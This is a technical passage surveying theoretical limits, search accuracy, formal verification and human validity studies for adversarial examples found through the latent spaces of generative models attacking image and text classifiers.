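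| Equally likely predictions | Median distance at most | Mean distance at most | Share of latent vectors within 1 of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | at least 68% |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.47 | at least 89% |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.28 | at least 98% |

For ten classes and latent vectors of 100 numbers, the published ceiling on the 25th percentile of the distance is 0.016 times the typical vector's length. The formula agrees with this, since it gives a distance of 0.158 and the typical length is about 10.

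These formulas don't depend on d, the number of latent coordinates. If the boundary is flat, the distance to it depends only on the coordinate perpendicular to it, which has a standard normal distribution for any d. The length of a typical latent vector does grow with d, and is roughly √d. In the 64-dimensional latent space that Zhao and colleagues used for digits, this length is about 8, so a median step of 0.36 is less than 5% of it.

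The ceiling is higher when the predictions are unbalanced. For a two-class classifier that gives the same answer for 99% of generated images, the median distance can be as high as 2.33, and for a constant classifier there is no limit. The theorem applies to latent vectors drawn from the normal distribution, but an inverter may place real photographs in less typical parts of latent space. A search may also miss the nearest fooling point. A reported average can therefore exceed the ceiling, as the digit averages of Zhao and colleagues do.

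### When a classifier reaches the ceiling

With two classes, a classifier reaches the upper bound exactly if the boundary between them is flat in latent space. Suppose the prediction depends only on whether the first latent coordinate, z₁, is positive. The distance to the nearest point where the prediction changes is then |z₁|, whose median is 0.67. The generator can make the same boundary strongly curved in pixel space.

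For a fragmented classifier, the distance is far below the upper limit. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of a checkerboard classifier, whose prediction alternates between neighbouring unit cubes of latent space. At least 1 − (1 − η)ᵈ of latent vectors are then within distance η of a change in prediction. For d = 64, the median distance is at most 0.011, about a sixtieth of what a flat boundary allows.

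They also state that the bound is exact more generally when the regions are linearly separable. This can't be true for three or more classes, because each class would have to occupy a half-space, and three half-spaces can't fill the latent space without overlapping. *The Gaussian Multi-Bubble Conjecture* (Milman and Neeman, 2018) proves that for up to d + 1 classes, the total boundary is smallest when each latent vector is assigned to the nearest of several equally spaced points. Three equally likely classes then meet at angles of 120 degrees. By the same kind of arithmetic, this arrangement has a median distance of about 0.49, while the ceiling for three classes is 0.54. The proof concerns the size of the boundary, so it doesn't rule out a slightly larger median.

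Trained generators seem to approach this arrangement. In *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*, Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2022) trained a GAN with three latent dimensions on three digit classes and found that the classes divided latent space in nearly this way. Their explanation is that a continuous generator can't jump the gap between two digits, so latent vectors near a border produce images that belong to neither, and a smaller border means fewer such images.

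### Why a short distance need not be an error

If the ten digits are equally common, even a perfect classifier has a median distance of at most 0.36, because the theorem covers the distance to any change of prediction, whether or not the new prediction is correct.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish such prediction-change examples from error-region examples, whose predicted class differs from their own true class. The two kinds are nearly the same when the classifier is accurate and the change is too small to alter the true class, but a step in latent space can be large enough to alter it.

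Fawzi and colleagues also proved that accurate classifiers share many of these changes. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of generated images, and no class is too common, then at least

1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/2) − 2δ

of latent vectors have a single step of length at most η that changes both predictions. For η = 2 and δ = 1%, this is 81%. A real change of class would produce exactly this agreement. The result is compatible with the poor transfer that Song and colleagues observed, since it guarantees only that a shared step exists, and a search against one classifier may stop somewhere else.

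The same reasoning applies to human vision, which also sorts images into classes. If a smooth generator with many latent dimensions produced natural images, small changes to their pixels would change the class people see. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust to such changes, no generator of this kind can describe natural images.

### From latent steps to pixel changes

A limit on pixel distance requires a limit on how fast the generator's output can change. If a latent step of length s never changes the image by more than Ls, the ceiling in pixel space is L times the latent one. For a generator of CIFAR-10 images, Fawzi and colleagues estimated that the prediction changes within a distance of 10% of the typical image's norm for at least a quarter of images. For house numbers, the distance was 36%. Real classifiers changed their predictions at much smaller distances. The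 estimates rely on gradient ascent from 100 latent vectors to find the largest change in the image, so the true ceilings are higher if the ascent missed a larger change.

These distances are in-distribution, and unconstrained distances can be shorter but not longer. Given any classifier f, let f̃ be the classifier that first projects an input onto the generator's closest output and then applies f. By Theorem 2, if the projection is exact, the unconstrained distance for f̃ is at least half the in-distribution distance.

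On generated images, f̃ and f agree. Let x be a generated image and x′ any altered input that changes the prediction of f̃. The generator's closest output to x′, G(z*), is at least as close to x′ as x is, so by the triangle inequality its distance from x is at most twice the distance from x to x′. Since G(z*) is a generated image with a different prediction from x, the in-distribution distance is at most twice the unconstrained one.

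It follows that no theorem covering every classifier can set a limit on unconstrained robustness below half the best achievable in-distribution robustness.

### Counting only errors

In *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) object that the 2018 theorem requires different classes to be close together in latent space. They treat a conditional generator as a separate generator Gᵢ for each class i. If Gᵢ produces only images of class i, the true class can't change, so every change from the correct prediction is an error.

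They apply the isoperimetric inequality to the set of errors instead of to whole classes. Let eᵢ be the classifier's error rate on class i, pᵢ that class's share of the data, and Lᵢ the steepness of its generator. The share of images within pixel distance ε of an error is at least

Σ pᵢ · Φ(Φ⁻¹(eᵢ) + ε/Lᵢ) − δ

where δ allows for rare latent vectors at which the generator is steeper than Lᵢ. If all the error rates are zero, the bound gives no limit on robustness.

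We can also use the inequality to calculate limits on latent distance. For a classifier with an error rate of 5%, the median latent distance to the nearest error is at most 1.64. The limit is 2.33 at an error rate of 1% and 3.09 at 0.1%. These limits also hold for an ordinary generator with one latent space for all classes. A classifier with ten equally common predictions and a 1% error rate must therefore have a change of prediction within 0.36 of the typical latent vector, but its nearest error may be 2.33 away.

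For example, Zhang and colleagues state that if ε/L is 1, a classifier with at least 5% error can't exceed 75% accuracy under attack. The 75% limit holds only if every class has at least 5% error. If all the errors fall in one of ten equally common classes, their formula gives a limit of about 92%.

To estimate L, they sampled 1,000 latent vectors with 2,000 random neighbours each and measured how much the image changed. The estimate was 8.6 for the digit 1, for instance, and 14.5 for photographs of jeeps. They then trained classifiers on generated images and attacked them with projected gradient descent. The table shows accuracy under attack, where ε is the Euclidean size of the pixel change. ImageNet10 is a set of generated photographs in ten classes.

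| Generated images | Limit and best result | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Theoretical limit | 98.2% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| | Best classifier | 94.8% | 83.5% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet10 | Theoretical limit | 83.5% | 81.8% | 80.0% |
| | Best classifier | 68.5% | 49.1% | 27.8% |

The real gap between the limits and the accuracies is probably wider. Random neighbours rarely lie in the direction in which the image changes fastest, so the method underestimates L, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. This makes the limits too low. A stronger attack could also reduce the measured accuracies. With or without these corrections, the isoperimetric bound explains little of these classifiers' vulnerability.

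Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the limit was too high. They searched for errors among generated images of the same class, within the same pixel distance. Accuracy under this in-distribution attack was much higher than under the pixel attack and closer to the limit, especially on ImageNet10. In principle, another classifier could make the same errors on generated images and no others. It would then be as robust to arbitrary pixel changes as the original was to in-distribution ones. So if the search missed few errors, much more robust classifiers are possible, although the argument doesn't show how to train one.

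They also report that for an ordinary digit generator, with L estimated at 27, the 2018 theorem implies nothing about pixel changes smaller than 3. This is true of its simplified forms, but with ten equally common predictions, the full sum still implies that the prediction changes within that distance for at least 18% of digits.

### Later work on the limits

The bound on errors assumes that errors are arranged to be as hard to reach as possible, which may be an arrangement no trained classifier would have. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, illustrate this with two normally distributed classes. The error region that grows least is a half-space at the far end of one class, where the inputs are easiest to classify. Real classifiers tend to fail on ambiguous images instead, so Zhang and Evans considered only error regions where human labellers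 disagreed about as much as they do on the mistakes of real models. For CIFAR-10 classifiers with at least 8% ordinary error and pixel changes of up to 8/255, this restriction lowered the estimated limit on accuracy under attack from 90% to 82%. The best model at the time reached 66%.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of pixels. If every class is concentrated in this way and the regions are far enough apart, a robust classifier exists. This is consistent with the 2018 theorem. The latent distribution is normal by design, so the ceiling in latent space doesn't change. But a continuous generator has to cross the gap between well-separated classes in a short latent step, which makes L large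 and raises the ceiling in pixel space.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues looked for this concentration in photographs of seeds and food and in AI-generated pictures. They estimated the volume each class occupies and found that it shrank at least exponentially as resolution increased. An earlier impossibility theorem, which assumes that classes are spread out, therefore gives no usable limit for these images.

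Attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolution by their measure, the average squared change per pixel. For one residual network with a denoising defence, the average needed for 90% success fell by a factor of four as image width rose from 64 to 400 pixels. But the larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the total Euclidean change roughly tripled. The required change shrank only relative to the size of the image, much as a fixed latent distance becomes a smaller fraction of a latent vector's length as d grows.

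## How close does a search come to the true minimum, and what does it cost?

A search can find a point that fools the classifier, but it may have missed a nearer one. With the settings Zhao and colleagues used for digits, random sampling typically stops at about twice the true minimum distance, even in the simplest case of a flat decision boundary, and it needs hundreds of thousands of queries per image. Ruling out nearer points requires a proof, and the published proofs for realistic generators cover either a few latent coordinates or a single line through a larger latent space.

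### Random steps towards a flat boundary

Zhao and colleagues state that the example their search finds "upper bounds the optimal adversary". The looseness of this bound depends on the shape of the classifier's decision boundary, and can be calculated exactly when the boundary is flat.

Suppose the boundary is flat in latent space and lies at distance δ from the starting point z₀. A random step of length ℓ crosses it only if the part of the step that points straight at the boundary is longer than δ. The steps that do so end in a spherical cap, the piece a plane cuts off a sphere. In d dimensions, the cap's share of the sphere is

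P = ½ · I_s((d − 1)/2, ½), with s = 1 − (δ/ℓ)²

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, which most statistics software can compute. The table applies the formula to the 64 dimensions of the digit generator. Its entries are arithmetic, not measurements.

| Step length | Chance that one step crosses | Expected crossings in 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5δ | 1 in 1.5 billion | 0.000003 |
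| 1.8δ | 1 in 1.3 million | 0.004 |
| 2δ | 1 in 90,000 | 0.06 |
| 2.2δ | 1 in 14,000 | 0.4 |
| 2.5δ | 1 in 2,100 | 2.4 |

The odds are so poor because a random step is spread over all 64 coordinates. Its component toward the boundary is typically only an eighth of its length, but a step of length 2δ reaches the boundary only if that component is at least half.

The iterative search works outwards in shells of width 0.01, with 5,000 samples in each. Adding up the expected boundary crossings over successive shells shows where it is likely to stop. The search has an even chance of finding a fooling point by 2.06 times the true distance for a boundary at 0.8, and by 2.12 times for a boundary at 0.4. More samples help very little. For an even chance of stopping by 1.5 times the true distance, the search would need about 440 million samples in every shell.

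The same arithmetic gives a looser bound for sentences, because Zhao and colleagues drew only 100 samples per shell in a 100-dimensional latent space. If the boundary were flat, the true distances would be roughly a quarter of their average distances of 0.12 to 0.26.

### The published distances and the ceiling

The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues limits the mean latent distance to a change of prediction to 0.47 for a classifier that predicts ten classes equally often. The published averages for digits are 1.24 for the random forest and 1.61 for LeNet. If sampling roughly doubled every distance, a classifier at the limit would have a reported average of about 1. Sampling error therefore accounts for a good part of the gap, but halving the published averages still leaves about 0.6 and 0.8, both above the limit.

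Some of the remainder may have causes other than search error. The ceiling is based on normally distributed latent vectors, and those of inverted test images may not follow that distribution. If the classes divide latent space into wedges that meet at the origin, doubling the length of an image's latent vector doubles its distance from the nearest border. Another possible cause is unbalanced predictions, which would raise the ceiling. Choosing ten test images of each digit doesn't rule this out, because the theorem applies to predictions over everything the generator can produce.

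The factor of two is also not a correction that a tester can simply divide out. It holds for a flat boundary, beyond which half of all directions eventually lead to a different prediction. Fooling regions can be much smaller, and the search then overshoots by more. (The averages come from the hybrid search, which gave similar results to the iterative one.)

### How sampling can reverse a ranking

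If sampling stretched every distance by the same factor, rankings would survive. It doesn't, because some fooling regions are harder to hit than others.

The search can rank two classifiers in the wrong order. In one example, classifier A has a single flat boundary 0.8 from the starting point. Classifier B has a flat boundary at 1.0 and also a small ball of errors, of radius 0.2, whose nearest point is 0.5 from the start. By the true minimum, A is more robust, at 0.8 against 0.5. But a random step has less than a 1 in 10³⁵ chance of landing in the ball, even at the best possible length, so the search will miss it and return about 1.65 for A and 2.04 for B, which makes B look more robust.

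The sampler measures something closer to the distance at which about one random direction in 50,000 changes the prediction. This distance is reasonable to compare across classifiers, and a tester worried about accidental failures may even prefer it to the true minimum, since B's pocket would almost never come up by chance. But an attacker who can follow gradients may find the pocket easily.

### Counting the queries

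Reaching a distance of 1.61 in steps of 0.01 takes 161 shells, which at 5,000 samples each means 805,000 queries for one image. The fourfold speed-up that Zhao and colleagues report for the hybrid search would reduce this to about 200,000, if the speed-up comes from making fewer queries. Their comparison covered 100 digits, so the hybrid search would have made about 20 million queries to LeNet alone. This is feasible when the classifier runs on a local machine. At the $0.001 per query that Clarifai charged for face recognition, one digit would cost about $200 with the hybrid search and $805 with the slower one.

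The searches on sentences needed far fewer queries. At 100 samples per shell, searching out to a distance of 0.26 takes only 2,600 queries, which is also why the bound is so loose.

A tester with only black-box access can avoid most of these queries by using a boundary walk, the method behind the query-efficient attacks of 2022 and 2026. Suppose the walk has found a point on a flat boundary in 64 dimensions and probes 1,000 random neighbours. Averaging the results gives the direction perpendicular to the boundary to within about 17 degrees. A straight line from z₀ in that direction meets the boundary at a distance of 1.05δ, so slightly more than 1,000 queries give a far tighter bound than 805,000 random samples. On a curved boundary, the walk may end at a point that is only locally nearest, but the distance to that point is still an upper bound on the minimum. A tester can also run both methods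 and keep the shorter distance.

### Errors from the inverter

All of these distances are measured from I(x), the inverter's estimate of the latent vector for x. If the generator can reproduce x exactly from some vector z_x, the inverter's error is e = ‖I(x) − z_x‖. By the triangle inequality, the distance from I(x) to its nearest fooling point differs from the distance from z_x to its own nearest fooling point by at most e.

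That limit can be as large as the quantity being measured. An error of 0.05 in each of 64 coordinates adds up to a length of 0.4, close to the ceiling of 0.47. If the errors point in random directions, most of this length runs parallel to a flat boundary, and the distance to the boundary changes by only about 0.05. Systematic errors are worse. An inverter that makes unusual strokes look more typical would tend to move ambiguous digits away from the boundary and make every classifier look more robust.

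If reconstructing an image already changes the classifier's prediction, the distance is zero, which can distort comparisons between classifiers. Suppose reconstruction changes the forest's prediction on 10 of 100 images and LeNet's on 2. The zeros alone would lower the forest's average distance by 10% and LeNet's by 2%, making LeNet look more robust than it should.

Na and colleagues excluded images whose reconstruction the classifier labels differently from the original. This can bias the sample towards easy inputs, because the excluded images are probably unusual. Another option is to compare each new prediction with the prediction for the reconstruction, f(G(I(x))), as in Fawzi and colleagues' definition of latent robustness. An inverter failure alone then cannot make the distance zero, but the distance applies to the reconstruction and may not reflect how robust the classifier is at x.

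### When a gradient search finds nothing

A gradient search easily finds the nearest point on a flat boundary, because the gradient in latent space points straight at it. Where a boundary has several nearby parts, the search can end at one that isn't the nearest. How much restarts help depends on the percentage of random starts that lead to the nearest part. If 5% do, five restarts miss it 77% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it takes 59 restarts. A tester doesn't know this percentage, and it can differ between classifiers, so a gradient search can reverse their ranking, just as sampling can.

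The annual competition for neural-network verification tools includes a test based on this weakness. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes SoundnessBench, a set of networks in which the designers planted counterexamples that are hard to find with projected gradient descent. Every problem in the set has a counterexample, so a tool that claims to have proved there is none probably has a bug.

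Another set in the competition tests image classifiers called vision transformers on images for which a long search did not determine whether an attack exists. Its designers ran projected gradient descent on each image with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, for up to 100,000 gradient steps. They removed the images for which this found an attack and those for which a simple verifier could prove that none exists, then drew the test set from the rest.

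### Proving that no nearer point exists

If a verifier proves that no latent vector within distance δ of z₀ changes the prediction, the true minimum is at least δ. If a search also finds a latent vector at distance Δz that fools the classifier, the true minimum lies between δ and Δz.

To get such a proof, the tester feeds the generator's output into the classifier and treats the two as one network, f(G(z)), whose input is the latent vector. The verifier has to show that the class stays the same over a whole region of inputs. It can't do this by trying points one by one, so it tracks sets of values through the network layer by layer.

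The simplest method, interval arithmetic, stores a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network. This is fast, but it ignores how the numbers depend on each other. Suppose z lies between −1 and 1, the generator outputs (z, 1 − z), and the classifier keeps its prediction as long as the sum of the two values is positive. The sum is always 1, so the prediction never changes. Interval arithmetic can't prove this, because it records only that the first value lies between −1 and 1 and the second between 0 and 2, which allows any sum from −1 to 3.

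More precise methods store linear relations between the numbers, which would settle this example. But they still enclose the generator's outputs in a convex set, and a convex set that contains two images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average. For the circle of radius 1, the set would include the impossible points inside the circle. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) found that three such methods could prove nothing useful about lines between the latent vectors of two images.

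### Proofs along a line

Mirman and colleagues' method, ApproxLine, handles a straight segment in latent space. ReLU, the most common activation function, passes positive numbers through and sets negative ones to zero, so a segment stays straight through a layer except where a number changes sign. The verifier can split the segment at those points and follow the pieces exactly, but the number of pieces can grow until the computer runs out of memory. ApproxLine limits the number of pieces by replacing runs of short neighbouring ones with boxes, to which it applies interval arithmetic.

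The test of ApproxLine used celebrity faces of 64 by 64 pixels. The decoder, used as the generator, had 74,128 neurons and 32 or 64 latent dimensions. A second network with 24,676 neurons detected 40 attributes such as baldness or a beard. For 100 pairs of faces with matching attributes, ApproxLine calculated lower and upper limits on the share of the line between them that kept each attribute. The average gap between the limits was less than 0.002, and the calculation took under 30 seconds. The exact method often ran out of memory, and random sampling at 99.99% confidence often failed to reach the same precision within a minute.

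In one test, they followed the line between a face and its mirror image, along which the decoder gradually turns the head. They proved that the detector's answers for 32 of the 40 attributes stayed correct along the whole line. In another, they moved a face in the latent direction that adds a moustache. The detector's answers for 30 attributes never changed, and its answer for "no beard" stayed the same for at least 83.522% and at most 83.528% of the line.

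These proofs cover networks much larger than most verifiers can handle, and latent spaces as large as that of Zhao and colleagues' digit generator. But a line is a tiny part of a 64-dimensional ball, so certifying many lines in random directions has the same weakness as random sampling. If a flat boundary lies at distance δ from z₀, a segment of length 2δ drawn from z₀ in a random direction crosses it only once in 90,000 times. The method suits questions about one named transformation, such as turning a head.

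### Proofs over a whole region

In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) certified full regions by using a generator with only eight latent dimensions. The generator takes a photograph and a latent vector and returns an altered photograph, so the vector describes only the alteration, such as fog or a slant. They trained a separate generator for each kind of alteration and centred the region on that alteration's average strength for the photograph.

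Their main difficulty was the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that generators often use in the last layer to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. A ReLU has two straight parts, which a solver can treat as two cases, but a sigmoid is curved throughout. Wu and colleagues handle it in four steps:

1. Replace each sigmoid with the region between two straight lines that enclose it.
2. Ask a solver whether any latent vector in the region changes the prediction under these looser rules. If none does, the proof is complete.
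3. If the solver returns a vector, run the real network on it. If the real prediction changes too, the vector is a genuine fooling point.
4. If it doesn't, tighten the lines around the values that misled the solver and go back to step 2.

The networks were small, with 200 or 400 hidden units in the digit generators and 192 in the largest digit classifier. Wu and colleagues increased the radius in steps of 0.02, with a limit of 20 minutes per attempt, until the verifier could no longer reach a result. For slanted digits, the average certified radius was 0.12 to 0.16, depending on the networks, and the last successful proof took about one and a half to three minutes on average. Without tightening the lines or splitting cases, the average radius was 0.08 to 0.10.

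The next table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images they could certify at three radii.

| Images and alteration | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, size | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Digits, slant | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Even the largest radius covers only mild alterations. If each of the eight coordinates may move by up to 0.5 standard deviations, the region contains fewer than one in 2,000 of the alterations the generator produces at random.

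An image may lack a certificate because the region contains a fooling point or because the solver ran out of time. This ambiguity matters for another of Wu and colleagues' results, a comparison of four ways to train a digit classifier. They measured accuracy on slanted digits from the generator, then the share of 500 correctly classified digits that they could certify.

| Training | Accuracy on slanted digits | Certified, radius 0.05 | Certified, radius 0.1 |
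|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Pixel-based adversarial training | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| Training on slanted digits | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that remain predictive in different conditions, ties for second place at the smaller radius and comes last at the larger one. Wu and colleagues conclude that it gives a less robust classifier than adversarial training despite similar accuracy. They may be right, but the percentages count successful proofs, so part of the fall from 91.4% to 37.0% could be because this classifier is harder to verify. A ranking based on proofs can be distorted when some classifiers are harder to verify than others, just as a ranking based on search can be distorted when some are harder to search.

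In eight dimensions, random sampling would also work well. A step in a random direction that is 10% longer than the distance to a flat boundary crosses it about once in 2,900 tries, so a shell of 5,000 samples would probably find it. The upper bound is already fairly tight in this setting, and the proof adds certainty, especially about small pockets that sampling could miss.

### Generators in the verification competition

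The 2025 competition included three sets of problems in which a generator feeds another network, all in the track that most entrants had voted for.

| Problem set | Second network | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN | estimates the distance to a vehicle in the generated picture | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| LinearizeNN | steers a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 |
| Dist Shift | classifies a slanted digit | 342,000 to 855,000 | 8 |

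Only Dist Shift tests a classifier, using the same kind of construction as Wu and colleagues' experiments. In cGAN, the generator receives a distance and four latent coordinates and draws a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier must show that this estimate stays close to the requested value over a small range of inputs. Kaulen and colleagues capped the total time for each problem set at six hours on rented cloud machines. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150.

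The largest of these networks has 68 million parameters but only five inputs. When a verifier can't reach a result for a region, it often splits the region into smaller ones and checks each separately. Halving every input range once gives a manageable 32 pieces for five inputs, but about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64 latent coordinates. A verifier can split more selectively, or split cases inside the network instead, but the number of latent coordinates may well be a greater obstacle than the number of parameters.

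One entrant, SobolBox, treats the network as a black box and searches for counterexamples by sampling and local optimisation. When it reports that no counterexample exists, its developer describes that result as high-confidence but unsound, meaning it can be wrong.

### Guarantees with a stated probability

A tester who can't obtain a proof can still estimate how much a failed search might have missed. If 5,000 random steps in a shell all leave the prediction unchanged, then with 95% confidence less than 0.06% of that shell fools the classifier. The boundary could still be much closer to the start, because a flat boundary at half the shell's distance cuts off only about 0.001% of the shell.

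Randomised smoothing gives a stronger guarantee by changing the classifier. It adds normally distributed noise to the input many times and takes a majority vote among the predictions. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability p of at least one half, then no shift of the input shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result of the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The tester has to estimate p from a finite number of votes. If all of 10,000 votes agree, R is about 3.2σ at 99.9% confidence. Ten times as many votes, all in agreement, raise it only to 3.8σ.

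Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, applied smoothing in the latent space of a conditional VAE, which takes a photograph and a latent vector and returns an altered version of the photograph. Noise in this space varies the fog, blur or lighting instead of adding random pixel noise. The method needs only predicted labels and doesn't depend on the size of the networks, so it can handle classifiers that exact verifiers cannot. The guarantee covers only the voting classifier, so the original classifier may still have fooling points inside the radius.

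Wong and Kolter used much larger latent distances than any reported for digits. Their attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers had radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, chosen as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the latent lengths of real corruptions. The ceiling of 0.47 doesn't apply when a classifier gives the same answer over the entire latent space, which a good classifier can do here because the latent vector changes only the corruption.

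### What a certificate assumes about the generator

A certificate covers the images the generator produces from a region of latent space, whether or not they resemble what the tester had in mind. If the generator never produces thick fog, a proof that the classifier is robust to the generator's fog doesn't cover thick fog.

Wong and Kolter set out two conditions for a generator that takes a photograph and produces altered versions. For each real pair of original and altered photographs, the search region must contain an image close to the altered one, and the generator must give the real alteration a reasonably high probability. They proved that a conditional VAE with a sufficiently low training loss approximately meets both conditions. On test images with CIFAR-10 corruptions, the closest image in the region differed from the real one by an average of 0.005 on their error measure, compared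 with 0.029 for random images from the region.

Neither condition keeps wrong images out. A region containing every possible image would fully meet the first, and the second limits wrong images only indirectly. Wrong images can make a proof fail for no good reason, because the verifier may find a "fooling point" whose image shows something else entirely. Wu and colleagues recommend that people inspect each counterexample to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. Mirman and colleagues likewise say their results are evidence about a classifier only if the generator is trustworthy, and are otherwise a check that the two networks are consistent.

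*Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) makes some allowance for this by defining robustness with one generator per class and a parameter for the probability that a generator produces a realistic image.

An ordinary generator also requires converting the photograph x to a latent vector I(x). A proof around I(x) covers G(I(x)) and its neighbours, which may not include x. The generators of Wu and colleagues and of Wong and Kolter take the photograph itself as an input, so they don't need to invert it, although a latent vector that leaves the photograph exactly unchanged may not exist.

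## Is the generated input still valid, and still in its original class?

Generated inputs that fool a classifier are often invalid or no longer in their original class. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) had people judge 1,819 such images, and the raters confirmed the original class in only 35% of them. The rest showed another class, showed nothing recognisable, or left two raters in disagreement. A latent-space search counts all of these as successes. The problem is worst for accurate classifiers, because they make few real errors, so the search is more likely to stop at an image that is invalid or has changed class.

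### Three outcomes that end a search

The constraint f(G(z)) ≠ f(x) requires only that the prediction change. Suppose a search starts from a handwritten 9 that the classifier recognises, and stops when the classifier answers "4". The final image could be any of the following:

- **A 9 with a flattened loop.** People still read it as a 9, so the classifier has made a real error.
- **A proper 4.** The loop has opened at the top, and the classifier is right.
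- **A tangle of strokes.** People don't recognise a digit at all, so no answer would be correct.

If the classifier had labeled the new 4 as a "7", it would have been wrong, but the search could not have detected the error because it has no true label for the new image.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the classifier's domain. A photograph of a car is therefore invalid for a classifier of animals. An input can be valid without being realistic, since a heavily edited picture of a dog can look artificial and still clearly show a dog.

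### The first human ratings

Zhao and colleagues asked people about validity, but not about class. For a pilot study, they picked 20 test images, two of each digit, and searched from each one for adversarial examples against both a random forest and LeNet. They collected 13 responses to each question. People said the adversarial example looked handwritten 88% of the time for the random forest and 71% for LeNet. When asked which of the two adversarial examples was closer to the original image, people chose the random forest's 87% of the time. They also found the changes that fooled LeNet more natural than those of the fast gradient sign method in 78% of comparisons.

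A similar pilot study on textual entailment used 20 sentence pairs, with four responses per question. Raters judged 86% of the sentences that fooled the recurrent network to be grammatical and 81% to be similar to the original. For TreeLSTM, the more accurate classifier, the figures were 78% and 58%.

The samples are small, and without ratings of unaltered digits it is hard to say how bad 71% is. But in both tasks, the examples that fooled the more accurate classifier were less natural and further from the original.

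Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assume small latent steps don't change the class, and they report that large steps did change it in some cases. They argue that the method still works because the classifiers concerned require much larger changes to be fooled.

### Two crowdsourced studies

Riccio and Tonella asked people to judge both validity and class. They ran five test generators (programs that look for inputs a classifier gets wrong) on handwritten digits, house numbers and ImageNet photographs. Every search started from an image of a 5 or, for ImageNet, of a pizza. Each generator produced 100 fooling images for each of the two digit datasets and 20 for ImageNet. Two of 220 crowdworkers viewed each image and either chose its class or rejected it as invalid. Riccio and Tonella discarded images if the two disagreed about validity.

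Two of the programs search through a generative model. Sinvad changes one coordinate of the latent vector at a time by a random amount, and Feature Perturbations changes the values computed in a generator's first layers.

| Starting class | Program | Raters agreed on validity | Valid, of those agreed | Original class kept, of those valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 5 | Sinvad | 96% | 100% | 58% |
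| | Feature Perturbations | 94% | 99% | 54% |
| House number 5 | Sinvad | 74% | 90% | 9% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 75% | 81% | 46% |
| Pizza | Sinvad | 50% | 60% | 83% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Nearly all the handwritten digits were valid, but more than 40% were no longer 5s. Most of Sinvad's house numbers were readable, but almost none were still 5s. This may be partly because the photographs are small and often include neighbouring digits. DLFuzz, a program that adds slight pixel noise, should rarely turn one digit into another, yet only 50% of its house numbers kept their class, compared with 99% of its handwritten digits.

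Maryam and colleagues used the same evolutionary search with three kinds of generator: a VAE, a conditional GAN, and Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that produces images by removing noise step by step. They generated 100 starting images for each generator and task and kept those that the classifier recognised. The search then ran for up to 250 rounds on a population of 25 latent vectors and stopped at the first image that the classifier got wrong. Two crowdworkers from a pool of 364 rated each result.

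Each cell below gives the number of images that fooled the classifier, the number of those that people found valid, and the number of valid images that kept their original class. The figures are for the larger of two initial mutation sizes.

| Task | VAE | Conditional GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| House numbers | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
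| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

The simpler generators gave more real errors on digits, and the diffusion model gave more on photographs. The VAE's share for teddy bears was high (9 of 14), but the classifier recognised only 14 of the VAE's 100 starting images. Maryam and colleagues write that the diffusion model preserved up to 32 times more labels than the GAN on CIFAR-10, but their counts are 37 and 5, a ratio of about seven.

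They also conclude that larger mutations do not clearly make images less valid or less likely to keep their class. Over all tasks and generators, 33% of the fooling images were confirmed as real errors with the larger mutations, and 38% with mutations a tenth of that size. But a search with small mutations can still travel far from its starting point in 250 rounds, and this one doubled the mutation size whenever a round brought no progress. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how far a search can move before the class changes.

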